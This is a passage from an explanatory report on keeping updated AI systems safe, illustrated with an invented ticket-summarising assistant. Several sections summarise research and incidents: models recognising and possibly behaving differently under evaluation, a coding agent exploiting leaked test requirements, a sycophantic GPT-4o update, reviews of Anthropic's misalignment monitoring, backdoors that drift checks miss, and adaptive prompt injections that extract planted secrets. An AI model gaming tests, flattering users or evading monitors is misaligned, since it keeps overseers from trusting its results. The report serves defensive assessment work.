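An organisation can use the results to assess itself or give an outside assessor access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", where a certification body's software processes the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for the decision.

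Another provision lets one organisation's program query another's assessment results, so that the status of a finished system takes account of the status of its parts. This would help the ticket company if its supplier offered such a connection and reported its model version through it, because the company would then learn about a model swap the same day. But a supplier that swaps models without telling customers has little reason to build the connection unless their contracts require it.

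The method depends heavily on the second step, where the organisation under assessment chooses the metrics and limits. An outside assessor can check these choices, unless the organisation assesses itself. ETSI wants the people who rely on the system to approve the measurement plan at the start, and again only after "significant changes", which it doesn't define.

### ETSI's two worked cases

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented systems, and one of them is an assistant for support tickets.

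| | Leaks of personal data | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| System | Summarises support tickets and drafts replies | Forecasts next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop |
| Source of the requirement | EU data protection law; the AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and security | The AI Act's articles on risk management and accuracy |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan finds personal data | Population stability index |
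| Limit | 0.5 per cent | 0.20 |
| Frequency | Weekly and at each deployment | Daily and at each deployment |
| Method | A model that finds names, plus a search for patterns such as email addresses | Comparison of the training data with recent live data |
| Result | 0.3 per cent: conformant | 0.27: temporarily non-conformant |

In the leak case, the requirement bars readable personal data from answers and logs, yet the limit allows it in one entry out of 200. ETSI explains that scanning tools raise false alarms, which makes a limit of zero impractical, and that the engineers judged anything below 0.5 per cent an acceptable risk. If the ticket company's assistant wrote 10,000 summaries a month, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30 flagged summaries. The system would be "conformant" whether those were false alarms or real leaks. Whether the sample is large enough to support the figure is a separate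 question.

The metric also counts all personal data alike. A customer's first name in a summary of that customer's ticket scores the same as a stranger's home address. The ticket company would do better with two metrics. One would cover personal data in general and have a lenient limit. The other would cover data about anyone except the customer, with a limit of zero and a person reviewing every hit.

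The weekly check covers changes that don't involve a new deployment, such as a support worker adding a solved case to the retrieval store. If the assistant starts quoting an address from that case, the leak could continue for several days before the next check.

### The population stability index

The drift case uses a measure of how far live data have moved away from the training data. Somebody divides a feature of the data into bins, such as price ranges or product types. For each bin, q is its share of the training data and p its share of the recent data. Then:

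PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. A bin whose share hasn't changed adds nothing, and a bin that has grown or shrunk always adds a positive amount, so movements in opposite directions can't cancel out. Suppose half the training tickets were about kettles and half about toasters, and kettles now make up 75 per cent:

- kettles: (0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75 / 0.50) = 0.25 × 0.405 = 0.101
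- toasters: (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25 / 0.50) = −0.25 × −0.693 = 0.173
- PSI = 0.101 + 0.173 ≈ 0.27

A shift from 50/50 to 75/25 gives about the same value as ETSI's forecasting example. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means stable data, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and above 0.25 means major drift. In ETSI's example, the team set its alert at 0.20. The index stayed above this for three days in a row, so the system temporarily lost its conformity status. The report set a deadline eight days later for retraining the model on recent data and adjusting its input scaling.

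The index measures how much the data have changed, not whether the change does any harm. An assistant that learned from thousands of tickets about both products will probably summarise the new mixture as well as the old one, despite an index of 0.27. Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than a false alarm. If the share of tickets that report a fire or an injury doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the index is only about 0.003, although these tickets matter most. Some changes don't affect the index at all. If the company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers may write the same complaints as before, but the right summary of "I bought it three weeks ago" is now different.

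New products such as scooters had no share of the training data, so q is zero and the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually avoid this by merging small bins or replacing the zero with a tiny number, and the size of that number affects the result.

Retraining on recent data will also lower the index almost regardless of whether it improves the model. The program presumably compares live data with the latest training data, and retraining on recent data makes the two similar. The forecasting company would pass on the day it released the new model, but would still need a separate test to find out whether the forecasts had improved.

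The index wouldn't reveal a hidden backdoor either. It is calculated from incoming tickets, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in the model's weights without changing what customers write. When the attacker uses the trigger phrase, it appears in very few tickets. Even if the company had a bin for tickets with that phrase, and their share rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the index would rise by only about 0.002, a hundredth of ETSI's limit. In practice there would be no such bin, because only the attacker knows the phrase. If the attacker planted the backdoor through poisoned tickets, the phrase is also in the training data, so it appears on both sides of the comparison. The leak scan would detect a backdoor only if the backdoor made the model reveal personal data, and only after the model had done so.

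### An argument that survives updates

Metrics are only part of the reason to believe that a system is safe enough. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers write down the whole reasoning in an assurance case, also called a safety case. This is a structured argument, linking claims to evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers traditionally finished the case and left it mostly unchanged until the design changed.

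Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for systems that change all the time. After every update, the developer has to support the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe" in four ways. For the ticket assistant's March fine-tuning, these might be:

- The update followed the formal change procedure, and the company can reverse it.
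- The new version does no worse than the previous one on the safety tests, or at least no worse to a statistically significant degree.
- Live indicators, such as the leak rate, stay within limits that the company set beforehand.
- An audit trail shows who checked the revised case and who approved it.

Every piece of evidence carries a date and a link to the version it describes. The second support, which compares each version with the previous one, is the weakest. A small test can easily miss a real decline, and comparing only with the previous version allows small declines to add up over successive updates, a problem known as bio-creep. The company's change plan limits this accumulation.

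Lee and colleagues haven't yet worked through an example of this template, but their case study, which applies a different one, shows why it is needed. In a pilot, a government let a system built on GPT-4o replace one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 invented bids, a human and the AI disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two humans. That is decent evidence for the system as tested. But the model belongs to OpenAI, and if OpenAI changed it, the 2.8 per cent figure would no longer describe the system in use. Lee and colleagues give updates outside the owner's control as one reason the traditional approach of freezing a configuration fails.

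A developer can also write a case that covers later versions from the start. Anthropic tried this with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and would also be very low for future models within a stated scope. The scope works like the list of permitted changes in an advance change plan and has the same weakness, because the developer must be able to tell whether a new model still falls within it.

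### Triggers for the most capable models

Companies that build the most capable models can't wait until release to reassess them, because a model may gain a dangerous ability during training. They have tied reassessment to time, computing power and capability, in different combinations.

In Europe, the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as by time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office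 when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The companies' own documents have contained more exact figures. Several use "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of each calculation.

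| Document | Time | Computing power | Capability or other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (July 2025) | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | One of several triggers that a signatory can choose | Before release, and when the case for accepting the risk weakens materially |
| OpenAI's draft framework (December 2023) | – | Every doubling of effective compute | – |
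| OpenAI's revised framework (April 2025) | – | – | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not yet covered by safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's first framework (May 2024) | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | Every sixfold rise in effective compute | Early-warning tests set below the danger level |
| Anthropic's policy (October 2024) | Every six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Every fourfold rise in effective compute | – |
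| Anthropic's policy, version 3 (2026) | A risk report every three to six months | – | Leaders and the board can veto big advances |

The account of version 3 of Anthropic's policy comes from *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi, who calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. Companies revise these documents often, so the older rows show how they have set triggers rather than what binds them now.

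Compute triggers are the easiest to apply, since a company knows how much computing power it has used. They miss changes that use little computing power, such as the fine-tuning on ten harmful examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Capability triggers are closer to the danger, but they work only as long as the tests still distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

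With any periodic check, a model can pass a danger level between two tests, so Google DeepMind sets the alarm in its early-warning tests some distance below that level. The distance has to be larger than the progress a model could make before the next test, which is hard to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misbehaving models.

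### Outside reviews of a periodic report

That August report, the second in Anthropic's series, describes the situation on 15 July 2026, about a month before publication. Since the first, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, also highlighted the disclosure of an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. Reports every three to six months evidently don't guarantee that a company finds a broken safeguard quickly. A continuous check that sent the classifiers known bad examples every day might well have found the gap within a day or two.

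The series has had some disciplining effect, because each scheduled report gives outsiders a written argument to assess. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February edition didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models weren't capable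 enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The other review, on the automation of research, had much deeper access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had become saturated, meaning that the models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic had also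 updated the threshold since the previous report. It may have had good reasons, but the change makes it harder to tell whether the models have come closer to the threshold.

The two reviews also came late, 97 and 113 days after the report's coverage date. With a new report due every three to six months, outsiders may finish checking one report about when the next is due. By October, customers were using Opus 5, which Anthropic had released after the coverage date. Release dates would also be a poor trigger for reassessment, because the most capable model in July was used only inside Anthropic. Anthropic describes a review before internal deployment, which is better timed, but the public sees its results only through the periodic reports.

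The argument in Anthropic's report also implies that its conclusion is valid only for a short time. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. The conclusion therefore depends partly on what the models can't yet do, and developers are working hard to make them more capable. In Srivastava's terms, capability is a critical dependency, so the evidence expires when a clearly more capable model starts running, even if the next report isn't due for months.

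## What a test after an update can show

The results of an ordinary regression test are easy to interpret. The tester gives the new version an input that the old one handled correctly, and the new output either matches the old output or doesn't. The ticket assistant's results are harder to interpret because it can summarise the same complaint in different words each time, and it might mention a burnt hand in nine summaries and leave it out of the tenth.

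Much of this variation is deliberate. The system picks each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable fragment, but answers can still differ because a server handles many requests together and the mixture slightly alters the arithmetic. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the effect with "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. Programmers try to repair flaky tests, but someone testing a language model has to accept the variation and measure how often the system gets a case right.

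Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a regression accordingly, as a fall in the success rate that exceeds a margin fixed in advance:

regression: new success rate < old success rate − margin

The tester runs each case many times, works out a range of plausible success rates, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Without the inconclusive verdict, a small test that finds no significant decline is easily mistaken for a pass. Detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per case, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing the drop. For an AI agent that works through many steps at $5 to $15 a run, a suite of 50 cases would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. Testers can save much of this by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, which cut the number of runs by 78 per cent in Bhardwaj's experiments. A ticket summary takes a single call to the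 model and costs far less, so the company is more likely to run short of people to check the summaries than of money.

### The number of outputs behind a leak rate

In ETSI's invented example, a support assistant passes with a leak rate of 0.3 per cent against a limit of 0.5 per cent. The reliability of that result depends on how many outputs the test covered.

Take the easiest case, a test with no leaks at all. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the chance of seeing n clean outputs in a row would be 0.995ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

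n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

So the company needs about 600 outputs without a leak. Dividing three by the number of clean outputs gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible leak rate. The company's change plan requires the assistant to report all 100 dangers in the test tickets. By the same rule, an assistant that reports all 100 could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

If the test does find leaks, at a rate p below the limit L, the usual textbook formula is:

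n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (L − p)² = 2.706 × 0.003 × 0.997 / 0.002² ≈ 2,000

An observed leak rate of 0.3 per cent in 2,000 outputs means six leaks. The formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which fits such a small count poorly. An exact calculation puts the highest plausible rate at 0.59 per cent, which is over the limit. At an observed rate of 0.3 per cent, the company would need about 3,600 outputs to show with 95 per cent confidence that the limit holds. An assistant that writes 10,000 summaries a month produces only about 2,300 a week, so one week's outputs would not be enough.

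Comparing two versions takes far more. Suppose the old version leaks in 0.3 per cent of outputs and the new one in 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the company needs this many outputs from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.002² ≈ 15,600

In live use that would take nearly seven weeks per version, but the company fine-tunes the model every month. It would have to run stored tickets through both versions instead, producing 31,200 summaries in all.

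These calculations assume that every output comes from a different ticket and that the tickets resemble the ones the assistant will receive. Running 60 tickets ten times each also produces 600 outputs, but they provide little evidence about how the assistant handles other tickets.

### Abilities lost behind a better average

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen, ten times each. A question counted as reliably changed if its success rate moved by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, a rule borrowed from clinical psychology. The newer Llama scored 1.6 points higher on average and the newer Qwen 2.8 points higher. But Llama became reliably better on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. For Qwen the figures were 15.3 and 12.7 per cent. The averages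 also don't show that Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and Qwen's count of worsened questions could have been due to chance. Still, the result for Llama is hard to dismiss. Cacioli also tested the common practice of running each question once at temperature zero. It missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Three runs per question would have been enough for a fairly reliable measurement.

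Researchers call an answer that was right in the old version and wrong in the new one a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* gives an example in which Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The way to find such losses is a paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same inputs and looks at where they disagree. Suppose the company tries two possible updates on the same 1,000 tickets:

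| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 940 | 940 |
| New version right | 950 | 950 |
| Tickets that the update broke | 5 | 45 |
| Tickets that the update fixed | 15 | 55 |

The averages are identical. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the disagreements:

(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken)

A result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Update A scores 100/20 = 5, so it is probably a real improvement. Update B scores 100/100 = 1, which could easily be luck. The 45 broken tickets are more useful than the score because somebody can read them. If 30 of them mention an injury, the company has found an ability that the update damaged.

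*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed, although a case that runs only once may pass or fail by chance. The company could run every ticket three times with each version and count a ticket as broken only if most runs with the new version fail.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simpler measure for systems that choose among a few outcomes, such as answering a request or passing it to a person. The measure is the share of inputs for which the two versions choose differently. It suits the assistant's urgency rating well. Under its plan, the company warns the support teams if the share of urgent tickets moves by more than 2 percentage points. If an update raised 40 ratings out of 1,000 and lowered 40 others, that share wouldn't move, but the new measure would be 8 per cent. Some of those changes may be improvements, so somebody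 has to read the 80 tickets. The measure also misses cases where the assistant leaves the fire out of its summary but still rates the ticket as urgent.

It is difficult to keep the old model only for the cases it handles better. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three cases it discusses showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In the other two, losing some of the new model's correct answers largely cancelled out the benefit of fixing its errors.

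### Detecting a silent change of model

Somebody has to know about an update to run a regression test after it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model suppliers disclose about changes after release. All nine offer versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can pin. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside tests. The ticket company should check that its own contract allows such tests.

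Customers can look for changes themselves. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a method in October that needs only the text of the answers. They designed it to catch resellers who advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. It exploits the fact that models are bad at choosing at random and have favourites:

1. The tester asks a trusted copy of the model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. There are five such prompts, and the tester sends each 1,000 times and stores how often each answer came up.
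2. The tester sends the same prompts 50 times each to the service under suspicion, 250 requests in all.
3. A statistical test compares the two sets of answers for each prompt, and a formula combines the five results into one.
4. The tester raises an alarm if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, each posing in turn as the others. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5 per cent of decisions were correct, and a check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. That average is a poor measure of false alarms, because only one in 16 of the services was the model it claimed to be. The design allows a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent, or two or three a year for a company that checks weekly. Repeating the check after each alarm would remove most of the false ones.

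The ticket company could use the method to check its own supplier by storing the answers on the day it approves a version and comparing later answers with them. It would learn that something had changed, but not what. Minor changes of settings, such as a neutral system prompt, also raised alarms for some models. After moderate changes, such as a request for lower-case answers, DeepSeek's model passed the check at most 1 per cent of the time, even though it was the right model. Such alarms are useful to the ticket company because a hidden change of prompt can also alter the summaries, though a reseller's customer might consider them false.

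Cheaper methods allow constant monitoring. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most probable first words are tied. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so the model starts giving the same word every time. Their method scored 0.90 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. They watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's change log confirmed one of these, a switch to a different model. An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), followed 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes in 29 of them. Changes can also be accidental, as in 2025, when faults in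 Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

A supplier that diverts only some requests to another model is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this with 200 requests. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test raised an alarm at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of checks on honest services. In one of the other three settings, it never detected the substitute. The test requires a local copy of the model, which the ticket company doesn't have.

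These methods can give conflicting results. *AgentProv* (2026) applied three of them to the same nine services. One method accepted seven as genuine, another accepted two, and the third accepted one. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run the regression tests and ask the supplier what happened, but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

### Attacks outside the test set

The company's plan includes 100 tickets with hidden instructions, and the assistant must follow none of them. A fixed set like this measures resistance to attacks that have already been written, so an assistant can pass and still be vulnerable to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each defence. Against most of them, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Human attackers succeeded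 in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that did best against a fixed set of attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all their planted secrets within ten rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all of them.

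An attacker can succeed through repeated attempts even without learning from the failures. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts below 5 per cent, the company would need to hold the success rate to about 0.05 per cent per attempt. Demonstrating that rate would take about 5,800 test attacks without a single success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who keeps resending the same trick gains less than this calculation suggests.

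Fresh red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the new version and adapt as they go, is a better test than a fixed set of attacks. It can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't prove that there are none. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against hidden instructions, also tests it with an adaptive attacker. The attacker made no progress, but the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness because the attacker's search had received no signal to learn from.

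In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The ticket company could use a similar filter to block any summary that contains an email address or telephone number absent from the customer's own ticket. A paraphrase might still get through. But updating the model doesn't change the filter, so the company can still rely on its old tests of the filter.

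### Tests that a model recognises or has seen

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently during it, and many models can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it examined, internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones clearly better than chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of any behavioural test, and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

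The evidence that models can recognise a test is stronger than the evidence that they behave differently when they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises research in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites work which found that models that mention being tested behave much as they otherwise would. These findings are reassuring for most present uses, but a regulator who has to rule out rare and deliberate misbehaviour can't rely on them much. The ticket company has an easier task than a laboratory, because its test inputs can be real tickets that reach the model through the usual program with the usual system prompt.

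Tests that get into the training data are a greater risk to the company. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training a small model on the test questions raised its scores by an average of 10.8 points across six benchmarks. The problem seems to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) cites audits in which, in 23 per cent of its attempts, a coding agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. Its predecessor had never done so. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. The paper proposes publishing a second score that marks every leaked question as wrong.

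Keeping a test private helps, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train it on another model's output. The company's 500 test tickets could also leak if a customer sends the same complaint twice and one copy ends up in the test and the other in the training data. The developers might also keep adjusting the system prompt until all 500 pass. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes this kind of tuning on public benchmarks, where people keep the methods that happen to score well and the score rises faster than the ability.

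*Measuring what Matters* recommends a held-out test set that nobody uses during development. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The company could set aside 100 recent tickets every month, hide them from whoever edits the prompt, and run both the old and the new version on them. Because both versions run on the same tickets, it doesn't matter if this month's tickets are harder than last month's.

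### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will pass every test, so a careful company also limits how many people they reach. In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of the work, and the company widens the share only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the new assistant summarises 5 per cent of the tickets, or about 500 a month. The chance that a fault shows up at least once depends on how common it is:

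| How often the fault occurs | Chance of at least one case in a week | Chance in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 summary in 20 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 44% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 39% |

A one-week rollout stage is good for catching common faults but nearly useless for catching rare ones. It also works only if someone notices the fault. OpenAI first released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

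A shadow run avoids the exposure. The new version summarises every ticket, but the support workers see only the old version's summary. In a week the company collects about 2,300 pairs of summaries and can read those that differ on a danger or an urgency rating. This suits an assistant that only writes text, but it would be much harder for one that issues refunds, because the company can't let both versions act on the same request.

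*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of tests, including cases that went wrong before, whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents change significantly, and then accepting the update or rolling it back. Rollback needs to be faster when the new version handles more of the tickets. A faulty version that omits one danger in every 1,000 summaries will omit about two in the first week if it handles all 10,000 tickets a month, but would take two months to omit one if it handled 5 per cent of them.

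Staged release and rollback don't work if the supplier replaces the model for everyone at once and doesn't keep the old one. Rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened. The company can correct a summary with a misplaced urgency rating, but it can't recall a customer's address once a stranger has read it. Staged release is therefore a reasonable way to find faults that can be corrected, but preventing leaks requires the output filter and tests before the new version handles any live tickets.

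## Who is responsible when the behaviour changes

A rollback works only if the old version still exists and somebody on duty has the authority to restore it. The ticket assistant's supplier decides how long an old version stays available, and the company decides who may switch back to it. Baselines for ordinary software make named officials responsible for a system. An AI system's behaviour can also change because of its supplier or because customers write about something new, so the company needs to name people in advance who are responsible for those cases too.

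### The five groups in ETSI's standard

ETSI sorts everyone connected with an AI system into five groups:

| Group | Whom it covers | In the ticket assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whoever creates or adapts a model or system | The supplier for its model, the company for the fine-tuned version |
| System operators | Whoever deploys or maintains the system | The company |
| Data custodians | Whoever controls access to the data and its integrity | The supplier for its training text, the company for tickets, manuals and solved cases |
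| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | The support staff |
| Affected entities | Other people and technologies that feel the effects | The customers, and the program that sorts tickets by urgency |

Developers must keep an audit trail, test what they release, supply security updates where possible and tell system operators about threats they can't resolve. System operators must test a system before deployment, log what it does and tell end-users before updating a model. Data custodians must keep an inventory of their data and make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. End-users' one binding duty is to help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

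ETSI's definition of affected entities oddly covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems. Read literally, this would exclude a customer whose report of a kettle fire the assistant leaves out. ETSI presumably means people who feel the effects without using the system. The wording has little practical effect, because the only provision that mentions affected entities is a recommendation to support them during and after a security incident. ETSI doesn't require the company to tell customers that the assistant has changed.

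The ticket company holds three of these roles, and the standard leaves it to decide which employee does what.

### Three changes to the ticket assistant

When the supplier retrains its model, it must test the new model as part of a security assessment, but ETSI only recommends that it share the findings. The company must re-run its evaluations and warn the support staff, but these duties depend on the supplier telling it about the change. ETSI's closest requirement to such notice is that suppliers provide the information operators need for their guidance to users, which a supplier could easily read as covering only the manual.

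When the company fine-tunes the model, it becomes the developer of the new version, while the supplier remains responsible for the original. If the new version starts omitting injuries, the two may disagree about who is at fault. The company can run the same tickets through the original model. If the omissions disappear, the company's training data are the likely cause. The test isn't conclusive, because the original model may fail in other ways on a prompt written for the fine-tuned one.

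The data can change while the model stays the same, for example when a support worker adds a solved case to the retrieval store or customers start writing about scooters. ETSI requires data custodians to repeat their checks when somebody revises the model, but neither of these events is a revision. Custodians don't control what customers write, and operators are only advised to monitor for drift. No binding rule would prompt anyone to act, so naming a responsible person matters most in these cases.

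The company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Supplier's new model | Monthly fine-tuning | Change in data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Head of support, with the security manager's agreement | Security manager, who confirms that the update fits the change plan | Head of support, who decides whether to keep using the assistant for the new product |
| Test | Test lead | Test lead | Test lead, who first writes tickets about the new product |
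| Announce | Support manager | Support manager | Support manager, who tells staff which tickets to read in full |
| Roll back | Shift leader | Shift leader | Shift leader, who turns off the summaries for the affected tickets |

The test lead should have no part in the training, because developers who have spent a week on a version want to release it. The shift leader should be responsible for rollback, because the company's change plan allows only four hours for it and the head of support may be asleep. Rolling back would not help with customers' questions about scooters, because the February model has no more information about scooters than the May one. The company should write a person's name and a deputy beside each title.

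### How a customer becomes the legal provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties, and Article 25 can move that role to another company. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways for a distributor, importer, customer or other third party to become the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can divide the duties differently in this case.
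- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The retailer that extends its hiring system to promotions and video analysis would probably become the provider through a substantial modification. The vendor then stops being the provider of the retailer's version, though it remains responsible for its other customers' systems. The vendor must also cooperate closely with the retailer. Under the July 2026 amendment, this includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing.

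The original provider has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception presumably can't help the hiring vendor, whose system was high-risk from the start. It matters more to a company that sells a general chat assistant.

CERRE finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, so the provider may never find out. The vendor could then send a routine update that nobody has tested on the retailer's rebuilt system.

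The ticket company built its assistant, so it is already the provider. If its managers began using the assistant to decide promotions, the high-risk duties would fall on the company without any transfer. The company's model supplier would come under a different paragraph of Article 25, which requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. CERRE notes that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) argues that suppliers should be able to rule out such use in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they knew of it and accepted it. This seems fair, but the ticket company would have to read the terms before building on the model.

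A separate rule covers the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), where the abbreviation stands for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one if the modification takes a third of the original computing power. Suppose the supplier's model has 100 billion weights and took 10²⁵ calculations to train. Training needs roughly six calculations per weight for each fragment of text. Three passes through 3,000 tickets of 1,000 fragments each come to 9 million fragments:

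6 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations

The company would need about 600,000 such runs to reach the threshold. The rule spares small customers the duties of a model provider, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed, because a very small run can change it.

### Notice, fixed versions and retirement dates

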